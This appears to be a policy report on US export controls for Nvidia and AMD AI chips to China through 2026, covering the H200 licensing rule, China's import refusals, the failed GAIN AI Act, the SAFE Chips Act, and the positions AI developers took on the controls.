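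BIS relies on paperwork for that. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the physical security at the customer's site, and list any companies from China, Russia and six other places that will rent the chips over the internet. A cloud company that rents out the chips must agree not to pass model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. The rule requires no technical check of a chip's location, although BIS needs to know where the chips are to enforce the conditions on who uses them.

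Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explained the change in a statement the bureau published with the rule, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia has made a similar argument. Kessler also pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told the news site The Information for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

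### Beijing's refusals

When BIS posted the rule, it was already doubtful that China wanted the chips. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

Little happened for the next six months. Washington granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia said they had generated little interest. In July, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). This included Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, Nvidia told investors to assume no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China the next quarter.

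Beijing then approved the first H200 deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, through import licences that it considered one at a time (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia's sales of chips to China followed these decisions closely:

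| Nvidia's financial quarter | Main chip | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| To April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion, nearly all before the licence notice |
| To July 2025 | H20 | none |
| To October 2025 | H20 | about $50 million |
| To July 2026 | H200 | under 1 per cent of data-centre revenue |
| To October 2026 | H200 | $2.4 billion |

The last figure is from Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) and covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200. If the tariff applied to the full price, it raised about $600 million for the US government. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so China accounted for a little over 2 per cent.

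The brief recovery ended on November 17, 2026, when Kress, who was running Nvidia while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was briefly away, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and expected no revenue from them. Technopolis News interprets this as a decision to stop testing Washington's patience, but reports that China was already refusing most H200 deliveries, so Nvidia gave up little. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

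Chinese companies seem to have been more willing to buy the H200 than their government was to let them. They spent $2.4 billion on it within about a quarter of Beijing's first approvals, which is hard to explain if the chip had simply become unattractive. The collapse in H20 sales a year earlier is harder to interpret, because Nvidia blamed both geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

### Which rules still apply in December 2026

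The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia and AMD can still apply to sell the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips in China. Anything above the two limits, including Blackwell, still faces a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

A further rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, did not withdraw the H200 policy and deals mainly with Chinese companies that use American chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*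 (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from avoiding the controls on physical shipments by renting access to chips instead.

It is less clear which rules apply to the H20. The licence requirement of April 2025 appears to stand, since the reversal in July only changed how the government handled applications. The 15 per cent arrangement had not been put into a regulation when Nvidia discussed it in August 2025, and so few H20s have been sold since then that the arrangement hardly matters.

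### Nvidia's argument for selling to China

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China. Huang has estimated the Chinese market for its data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. Nvidia has never sold at that rate under the controls. Annualised, its best recent quarter for the H20 comes to $28 billion, including the chips it could not ship, and its best for the H200 comes to under $10 billion. These figures do not refute Huang's estimate, because he was describing a market in which Nvidia could offer more competitive products than the H20.

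The public argument is about American power. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", in Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*. Applied to China, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will go on writing their software for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, and will remain dependent on American technology.
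2. The money they spend pays for American research into the next generation of chips.
3. The same money does not go to Huawei, which would use it to catch up.
4. A ban reverses all of this. It drives developers to Chinese chips, costs American companies revenue and hands Huawei a protected market.

Huang still made the last point in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who disagrees and opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them.

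### Does selling keep China dependent?

The first step is right that Chinese developers want advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Developers may also have used smuggled chips.

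But this evidence also weakens Nvidia's case. If Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's best hardware through years of restrictions, legal sales in China were not what kept them on CUDA. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule on remote access to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Some of that would be lost sales to customers with no link to China, but the total is about as large as the entire market that Huang said Nvidia could not reach. This suggests that a good part of Chinese demand had moved to Malaysia or Singapore and stayed with Nvidia.

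China's dependence on American chips also gives the United States limited power, mainly the ability to cut off the supply. Each time it does so, or threatens to, China has more reason to find another supplier. For example, Nvidia was on course to sell $7.1 billion of H20 chips in one quarter before the government stopped the sales for three months. After the government allowed them again, Nvidia sold $50 million. That supports Nvidia's warning that bans do lasting damage, but does not prove it, because Beijing had wanted independence from American chips long before April 2025 and might have discouraged purchases anyway.

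Whatever the cause, American permission is no longer enough to produce the dependence Nvidia describes. Beijing also has to allow the imports, and it has shown it will limit them to leave room for Chinese chips.

### Research money and Huawei's revenue

The claim about American research is the weakest part of the argument. Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62 per cent more than a year earlier, although its sales to China had almost disappeared by then. In the same period it spent $39.8 billion, about three times as much, buying back its own shares. Nvidia is therefore not short of money for research, and another few billion dollars from China would probably change little.

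Not all of that money would be extra, either. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of what it makes anyway, so sales to China would partly replace sales to other customers. The argument may have been stronger in early 2025, when Nvidia's total sales were smaller and the H20 made up a larger share of them, and it might be stronger again if demand elsewhere fell. AMD, which has far less revenue than Nvidia, could also have a better claim to need the Chinese market.

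Whether U.S. chip sales to China take revenue from Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei has unsold chips, it may lose a sale when a Chinese company buys an H200. If it can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales don't reduce its revenue, and China ends up with more chips.

The second case looks closer to the truth, at least for 2024 and 2025, because Huawei seems to have been unable to meet demand and so would have lost little business to Nvidia. Huawei's reported output in 2024 was about a fifth of what Nvidia legally sold in China, and in June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

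Nvidia's better argument is that bans strengthen Huawei over the longer term. Guaranteed customers give Huawei a reason to build more factories, and programmers who have to use its chips will gradually improve its software. James reports that Chinese chips have been taking over the domestic market, which fits this argument, but this happened while Washington was allowing sales of first the H20 and then the H200. Beijing's import policy protected Chinese manufacturers in those months, and Washington cannot remove that protection by issuing more licences. The American bans may have helped persuade Beijing to adopt the policy. If so, Nvidia's prediction was right, but allowing sales again came too late to fix the problem.

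### How much computing power the H200 would add

Nvidia's four steps do not address what China would do with the chips. Under their licences, ByteDance and Tencent could reportedly buy 100,000 H200s each, with a combined TPP of about 3.2 billion. If the million Nvidia chips that legally reached China in 2024 had all been H20s, their combined TPP would have been about 2.4 billion, so the two companies' purchases would exceed that year's legal supply by about a third.

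Actual sales were smaller but still significant. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips in the quarter to October 2026. It does not publish its prices, but at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, with a combined TPP about half that of the million H20s.

The gain is smaller for running finished models, where the H20 was already nearly as good. Its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 4,800 for the H200. A million H20s therefore had as much bandwidth as more than 800,000 H200s, and the same 80,000 H200s would have added only about a tenth as much. The H200 decision helped China most with training new models, the use BIS had tried hardest to restrict since 2022.

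## The GAIN AI Act, September to December 2025

Some members of Congress resisted the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. On September 2, 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed requiring chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. They called the measure the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act.

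Banks and Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the main defence bill. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, legislators attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. The Senate passed its defence bill with the amendment in October. House and Senate negotiators left the amendment out of the final version in December, after Nvidia, its trade association and the White House had campaigned against it.

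### Which chips and countries the bill covered

The amendment, which the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) prints in full, covered any chip that met at least one of these tests:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or a total of 1,700 for the two together

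The TPP tests come from BIS's 2023 rule, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just outside them. The bandwidth test was new and would have covered the H20, whose memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit. Nvidia could not have reduced the bandwidth below that limit without giving up the chip's main selling point.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send these chips to any country outside three BIS groups made up largely of US allies and partners. They would also have had to certify that American customers came first when selling to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The certification requirement would also have covered any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence base for an embargoed country. The amendment did not name these host countries, so a company selling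 to a Gulf state, for example, could not have told from the text whether it had to certify anything.

### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose that a Chinese internet company had ordered 10,000 H20s from Nvidia under the September text. The order would have gone like this:

1. Nvidia decides to make the sale and posts a notice for American buyers, giving the quantity, the price and the other terms. BIS runs a website for these notices.
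2. American buyers have at least 15 business days, or three weeks, to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. A startup asks for 2,000 and a university for 500. Nvidia has to serve them first, which leaves 7,500 for the Chinese company. If the American requests had added up to 10,000, the Chinese order would have ended here.
3. Nvidia works out whether it can sign the certification for the remaining 7,500. It must have no backlog of American requests for the H20 or "a comparable" product. It must foresee no such backlog, and no loss of production capacity for American customers, as a result of the sale. And it must not be giving foreign buyers a better price or better terms than Americans get.
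4. If Nvidia cannot certify all of this, BIS has to refuse the licence.
5. If Nvidia does certify it, BIS reviews the application in the usual way and can still refuse.

Supporters mostly talked about step 2, the right of first refusal, which lets one party buy before the seller can deal with anyone else. Step 3 would probably have mattered more. Few American companies wanted the H20 when they could buy better chips, so Nvidia could have kept posting notices and lost hardly any Chinese sales. But if BIS had decided that the H200 was comparable to the H20, a single American company waiting for H200s could have blocked the whole Chinese order, and in a long shortage the rule would have worked as a ban.

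The Senate added another condition before it passed the amendment, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. Exporters would have had to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home markets. An internet company with customers in several countries could hardly have met that condition.

The amendment included a statement that Commerce should refuse all licences for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The statement expressed Congress's view and did not bind BIS.

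### The industry association's letter

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected within three days, in a September 5 letter to congressional leaders. Its president, Neuffer (2025), called the amendment an "unprecedented expansion" of export controls and said that companies would be unable to comply. AMD belongs to the association, so the letter represented its position as well as Nvidia's. AMD had a similar interest because the government had just cleared its MI308 chip for sale in China.

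The September text supports some of Neuffer's complaints. It did not define a backlog, and because chipmakers build many of their products to order over several months, BIS could have counted their normal queue of orders as one. The text also did not require an American who asked for chips to buy them, so a company could have delayed a rival's export just by expressing interest. The notices would have made prices public. The text had no exception for chips in gaming hardware, although few people thought those endangered national security.

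Neuffer overstated the reach of the amendment, however. He warned that it would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and said that all licence applications risked refusal. Most of those countries would only have faced a licence requirement. The certification, and the automatic refusal attached to it, applied to embargoed countries and to countries hosting their bases.

Banks and Warren dealt with several of these complaints when they introduced the measure again as a separate bill on November 6. They had four more sponsors by then: the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) differs from the September amendment like this:

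| | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Any chip that met the tests | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| Foreign buyers affected | Those in embargoed countries or countries hosting their bases | Those located or headquartered in embargoed countries, Hong Kong or Macau |
| Public notice | Had to give price and quantity | Need not reveal prices, customers or contract terms |
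| American buyers | Had to ask for the chips | Also had to take "material steps" to buy them within 15 business days |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented requests that the seller cannot fill in a normal time |

The November bill also covered a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, because the company's headquarters were in China. The September certification had covered such a data centre only if Malaysia hosted a foreign base.

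The November bill also offered American cloud companies a licence exemption. A "trusted" American company could have shipped chips to most of the world without a licence if it kept control of them, met security standards and kept at least half of its computing power in the United States. This resembled the diffusion rule's universal status.

A companion bill in the House, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), was nearly the same, but it required American purchases to be on the terms the seller had offered the foreign customer. The November Senate bill left this out. The omission was awkward because the Senate bill protected the seller's prices from disclosure but did not explain how an American company could decide whether to buy without knowing the price. It left BIS to resolve this in regulations.

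The revision was harder on Nvidia in one respect, because it defined a comparable chip as one that used a similar production process, infrastructure or supply. A Chinese order for H20s could therefore have failed because American buyers were waiting for a quite different Nvidia chip made on the same production lines.

### Were American buyers going without chips?

The case for the bill depended on a shortage of advanced chips. The bill's September text asserted that demand for them "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans were waiting many months to get them. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, pointed out that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. He also quoted Huang, who had told investors in August 2025 that everything was sold out.

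Nvidia denied that any of this harmed American buyers. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," it said in a statement quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. It also said Huang had been talking about cloud companies renting out all their chips, not about Nvidia running out of chips to sell. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

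Nvidia's distinction between selling and renting chips is real but does not help it much, because cloud companies that have rented out all their chips will usually want to buy more. The exception is a company without the space or power to run them, and in late October two of the largest buyers described that problem. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that the company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, said power might be the bottleneck and chips could become one later. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes both of them to argue that Congress was worrying about the wrong shortage.

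This is good evidence about Microsoft and Amazon, but weaker evidence about startups and universities, the buyers Warren said she wanted to protect, because chipmakers have good reason to supply their largest customers first. It also makes Microsoft's support for the bill harder to explain as a simple need for chips. The situation was changing quickly, however, and in November Nvidia itself reported that the cloud providers were sold out.

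Supporters went further, claiming that each chip sent to China left one fewer for other customers. Gregory Allen, the policy analyst who had testified to Congress about the A800, told Transformer for *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that since 2022 customers had wanted many more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make. He argued that chips sold to China would therefore have come at the expense of customers elsewhere, especially in the United States. Nvidia answered on social media that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its supply of other products.

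Which of them was right depends on when Nvidia made the H20s. The April ban had left it with a large stock of unsold chips. Shipping those to China would not have reduced the supply of chips for Americans, who mostly did not want H20s. Making new ones could have, because an H20 uses the same die as an H100 and so takes up as much silicon as that far more powerful chip. Brian McGrail, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told Transformer that Nvidia could in theory use the factories to make more Blackwell chips instead.

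Nvidia's sales to China had very little effect on American buyers in autumn 2025, whatever the state of supply, because it sold hardly any H20s in the quarter in which the Senate voted. But before the April ban it had been selling billions of dollars' worth of them a quarter. It was also developing the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China that MacKenzie described as more powerful than the H100. Sales on that scale, of chips from the same production lines, could well have lengthened American waiting times. So the supporters had reason to worry about future delays, but they presented the delays as already happening.

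Nvidia's position was awkward too. If no American customer was short of chips, Nvidia could have certified that, and the bill would have added three weeks and some paperwork to each Chinese order. In September, Nvidia could reply that "backlog" might include normal delivery times. The November bill removed that objection by counting only orders that were late by the industry's usual standards, but Nvidia continued to oppose it.

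Brookings identified a better reason for chipmakers to worry, which was that officials could easily decide after a shortage that a company should have foreseen it. The company would have had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee a shortage in the next 12 months. The November bill increased this risk by counting what a company told its investors as evidence of what it could foresee. Chipmakers like to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, but under the bill, Huang could not have said so on an earnings call and then certified that Nvidia could not reasonably foresee a shortage.

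Brookings also thought that Chinese buyers would pay less for chips if an American company could take them at the last moment. That seems right for buyers with other options. The lower price matters less in a shortage, because the American company would pay what the Chinese buyer would have paid, and Nvidia would lose nothing on the chips.

### Weaker chips and Chinese law

The trade lawyer Thomas Howell raised a different objection in a piece published by CSIS. He argued that the controls were originally meant to keep the most advanced chips from China, whereas this bill would also restrict weaker chips that posed no threat to national security. He called that protectionism for American chip buyers.

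Howell was right that the bill did not depend on how dangerous a chip was. It would have let China buy any number of H20s as long as no American company was waiting for them, even if the chips helped the Chinese military. Banks seems to have wanted both to give American buyers priority and to keep chips from adversaries. On Steve Bannon's podcast, he presented the bill as a way to keep American chips from the country's enemies, which is an argument for banning sales rather than for letting American companies buy first.

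Howell had less support for suggesting that these chips were harmless and otherwise unrestricted. Since April, Nvidia had needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and SemiAnalysis had calculated that the chip outperformed the banned H100 at running language models.

Chinese law might have caused Nvidia the most practical trouble, but neither side said much about it. China's antitrust regulator has attached terms to its approval of some chip mergers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that such terms can require a company to treat Chinese customers the same as others, and that Nvidia's 2020 terms oblige it to let them buy a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025, while the Senate was considering the amendment, the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken its 2020 terms. A US law requiring Nvidia to serve Americans first would have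 made the regulator even harder to satisfy. It would also have given the Chinese government another excuse to punish Nvidia or shut out its chips, though that would not have been a reason for Congress to give way.

### The campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia's lobbying relied heavily on Huang. Transformer credits his lobbying at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, with changing the president's mind about the H20 in the spring. Banks and Warren wrote their amendment partly in response to that success. In early December, while negotiators were settling the final defence bill, Huang was in Washington to meet Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee.

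Nvidia publicly attacked both the bill and the people behind it. It told reporters that the measure would "restrict competition worldwide" to solve a problem that did not exist, and compared it to the diffusion rule, which it said was based on "doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is Silicon Valley slang for somebody who thinks AI could destroy humanity. The label is often aimed at effective altruism, a movement that began nearly two decades ago to make charity do as much good as possible. Some of its members came to see AI as one of the greatest dangers to the world. Nvidia portrayed the bill as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by such people.

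This was a poor description of the bill, which mentions waiting times, startups, arms embargoes and production capacity, but not AI escaping human control. Its main sponsor was a conservative Republican who promoted it as "America First", and American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote to the Senate in support. Some Republicans who backed the bill were astonished to be accused of belonging to the other side of a Silicon Valley quarrel.

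The connection Nvidia drew had some basis. McGrail's organisation is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. People who worry about AI catastrophes did want fewer chips to go to China, and some of them worked to pass this bill. But their motives have no bearing on whether American startups were waiting for chips, a question on which Nvidia's own chief executive had given the other side its best quotation. By using the label, Nvidia changed the subject from that factual question to political loyalty.

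Transformer found that none of the leading AI companies had published a formal statement on the bill by early October. MacKenzie, who wanted the bill to pass, said they were silent because Nvidia could move a critic "to the back of the line" for chips, but he was guessing at their reasons. That fear only makes sense if chips were scarce enough that customers had to wait for them.

### How the bill passed the Senate and then disappeared

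On September 4, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, added a version of the measure to his package of changes to the defence bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, proposed the same language in the House, but Baker Botts reports that House leaders did not allow a floor vote on it. The House passed its defence bill without the measure on September 10.

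By late September, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was urging Republican senators to drop the measure. The administration feared that it would interfere with recent deals to sell chips to China and with a wider plan to spread American technology across world markets, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Sacks made much the same case as Huang, and added that every delay over paperwork helped Huawei.

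The Senate passed the defence bill anyway on October 9, by 77 votes to 20. Supporters celebrated this as a victory for the GAIN AI Act, but the chip measure was one small part of a huge bill that pays for the armed forces. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the measure was in a package of amendments that counted as noncontroversial. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), senators held separate recorded votes on eight other amendments that day, but none on this one. The vote therefore shows that Sacks had failed to get the measure removed, but not that 77 senators would have defied the White House over chip exports.

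The two chambers then had to agree on a single text. At the end of October, Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2025) noted in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* that the chip measure had no counterpart in the House bill and would have to survive those negotiations. In the first days of December, two people familiar with the talks told Nextgov that the final text would leave the measure out (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025), and Congress passed the defence bill without it later that month.

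Nvidia had won, but it is hard to know how much its lobbying contributed. The measure was easy to drop because only one chamber had passed it, and the president's advisers opposed it. The administration also had its own reason to want it dropped. On December 8, days after news that the measure was out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required BIS to refuse those sales whenever Nvidia could not certify that American customers came first, so Trump could not have promised them to Xi or anyone else. Huang's influence was probably greatest earlier in the year, when he helped persuade Trump that selling to China was a good idea, which meant that he and the White House wanted the same thing by December.

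### The Secure and Feasible Exports Act

Parts of the measure came back within weeks, when BIS attached certifications about American supply to H200 sales in January 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). But the January rule does not require public notice or include a right of first refusal. American companies that want the chips do not learn about Chinese orders, so BIS has to identify any shortage itself. BIS can also change or withdraw the conditions at any time, which it could not have done with a law. Banks tried again in the 2026 defence bill, proposing that the Commerce Department certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

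In early December 2025, as the GAIN AI Act was being dropped from the defence bill, two other senators, the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons, introduced a simpler bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, or SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to refuse any licence to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea chips more powerful than those already allowed. After that, the department could have loosened the limits, but only if it briefed Congress a month in advance.

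The GAIN AI Act would in principle have let China buy an H200 if no American buyer was waiting for one and BIS agreed, while the SAFE Chips Act would have barred all H200 sales to China until the middle of 2028. The H20 was the main target of the GAIN AI Act, but the SAFE Chips Act would not have affected it because the government was already allowing its sale.

Ricketts and Coons therefore avoided the argument about shortages that had taken up most of the autumn. Nvidia could not have defeated their bill by proving that every American customer had enough chips, and BIS would not have had to judge what counts as a backlog. But the bill brought back the older disagreement about whether selling powerful chips to China keeps it dependent or helps it catch up, and on that question the White House had taken Nvidia's side. Trump announced the H200 decision a few days after they introduced the bill.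 If Congress had passed it first, the Commerce Department could not have granted the H200 licences it issued in May 2026.

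## AI developers that backed tighter controls

Some of Nvidia's biggest customers wanted the government to restrict its sales. Starting in January 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for tighter controls, and by November Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act. But Microsoft had also tried to loosen the diffusion rule that spring. The AI companies never took a unified position, and each company's views varied by measure.

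### What each company asked for

Anthropic backed tighter controls most consistently. On January 6, 2025, a week before the diffusion rule came out, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Later that month, Amodei wrote that the H20 should be banned. Anthropic asked the White House for the same ban in March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

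Anthropic made its most detailed requests in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on April 29. It wanted the diffusion rule to start on time and to stay in force during any revision. The rule let buyers order up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered because smugglers could abuse such orders. Thirty front companies ordering the maximum could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than the three-year cap for a country in the middle group.

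Anthropic was willing to let middle-group countries have a larger chip allowance if their governments signed anti-smuggling agreements with Washington. It proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign such an agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The administration dropped the rule two weeks after Anthropic sent these proposals.

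Anthropic then concentrated on China. In June its co-founder Jack Clark asked a House committee to strengthen the controls and stop smuggling, but his statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), endorsed no particular bill. On December 2 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Ricketts and Coons, the sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), urged the administration not to let any company sell chips like the H200 to China. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell such chips there. In January 2026 Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

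OpenAI took a middle position on the diffusion rule. In a submission to the White House on March 13, 2025, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed keeping the rule's three groups of countries but moving many more countries into the top group and abolishing the national caps. Only countries that had failed to stop chips from reaching China and its partners would stay in the middle group. He wanted to keep the existing controls on China and suggested extending them to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training". RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Lehane did not name the H20, but it was well suited to inference.

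OpenAI also came closer than the others to asking for location verification. Lehane suggested that buyers in riskier countries could have advanced chips if they used "hardware-enabled mechanisms" to prevent diversion. These are safeguards built into the chips or the machines around them, and could include a location check. He did not say which mechanisms he meant, and he wanted government and industry to work together to develop them further.

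Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was "confident" it could comply with the diffusion rule, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*. On February 27, in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, its president, Brad Smith, asked Trump to change the rule. Smith objected to the limits on American companies' data centres in countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to GeekWire. He also warned that Beijing was using the rule to tell other countries that they could not rely on the United States, Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) reports. Microsoft's tone had probably changed more than its position, since it had reportedly lobbied the Biden administration against the rule before it came out.

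Google complained in its March submission that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. But the submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also asked for more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including AI tools to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers.

Meta did not publicise its proposals to the White House, according to Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025). Amazon's views on the diffusion rule are also hard to establish. TechNet, a trade association, asked the administration to review the rule in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists Amazon and Meta as members. But a trade association's letter is weak evidence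 of what any one member wants. Obsolete also lists Anthropic as a member, and less than six weeks after TechNet's letter, Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule.

Most public information about the companies' views on the GAIN AI Act comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters summarised but could not immediately verify. According to the report, Microsoft had publicly supported the bill, Amazon's cloud staff had privately told Senate aides that they supported it, and Anthropic also backed it. Google and Meta had taken no position. Chhabra's testimony a few weeks later did not mention the bill.

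In the table, a dash means that these documents and reports do not give a position.

| Company | Diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act | Sales to China | Checks on where chips go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep and tighten (April 2025) | For, according to the press (November 2025) | Ban the H20 (January 2025) and chips like the H200 (December 2025) | More money for BIS and agreements with governments (April 2025) |
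| OpenAI | Keep the groups, drop the caps (March 2025) | No formal statement by early October 2025 | Keep the controls and perhaps add chips (March 2025) | Hardware safeguards in riskier countries (March 2025) |
| Microsoft | "Confident" (January 2025), then for changes (February 2025) | Publicly for, according to the press (November 2025) | – | – |
| Amazon | – | Privately for, according to the press (November 2025) | – | – |
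| Google | Too burdensome (March 2025) | No position, according to the press (November 2025) | – | Better tools for BIS (March 2025) |
| Meta | Proposals not publicised (March 2025) | No position, according to the press (November 2025) | – | – |

Anthropic has said surprisingly little about location verification, given how worried it is about smuggling. Neither its comment on the diffusion rule nor its testimony the same year asked for it. In mid-2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported MATCH and OVERWATCH, two pending bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but did not mention the Chip Security Act, the main bill on location verification.

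### Why Anthropic wants China to have fewer chips

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. New methods keep making each level cheaper, at his guess by about four times a year. Developers spend the savings on a better model rather than buying fewer chips, because a more capable model is worth so much to them.

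Amodei was responding to the many people who thought DeepSeek had made export controls pointless by training a good model cheaply. DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost about $6 million. Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier, at "a few $10M's". He reasoned that costs should have fallen fourfold in a year, and that V3 was behind the American models by another factor of two, so a model costing an eighth as much would have been normal progress. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend predicted. This result depends on Amodei's guess about the trend. If costs were only halving every year, the expected saving would have been fourfold, and DeepSeek would have been slightly ahead of the trend.

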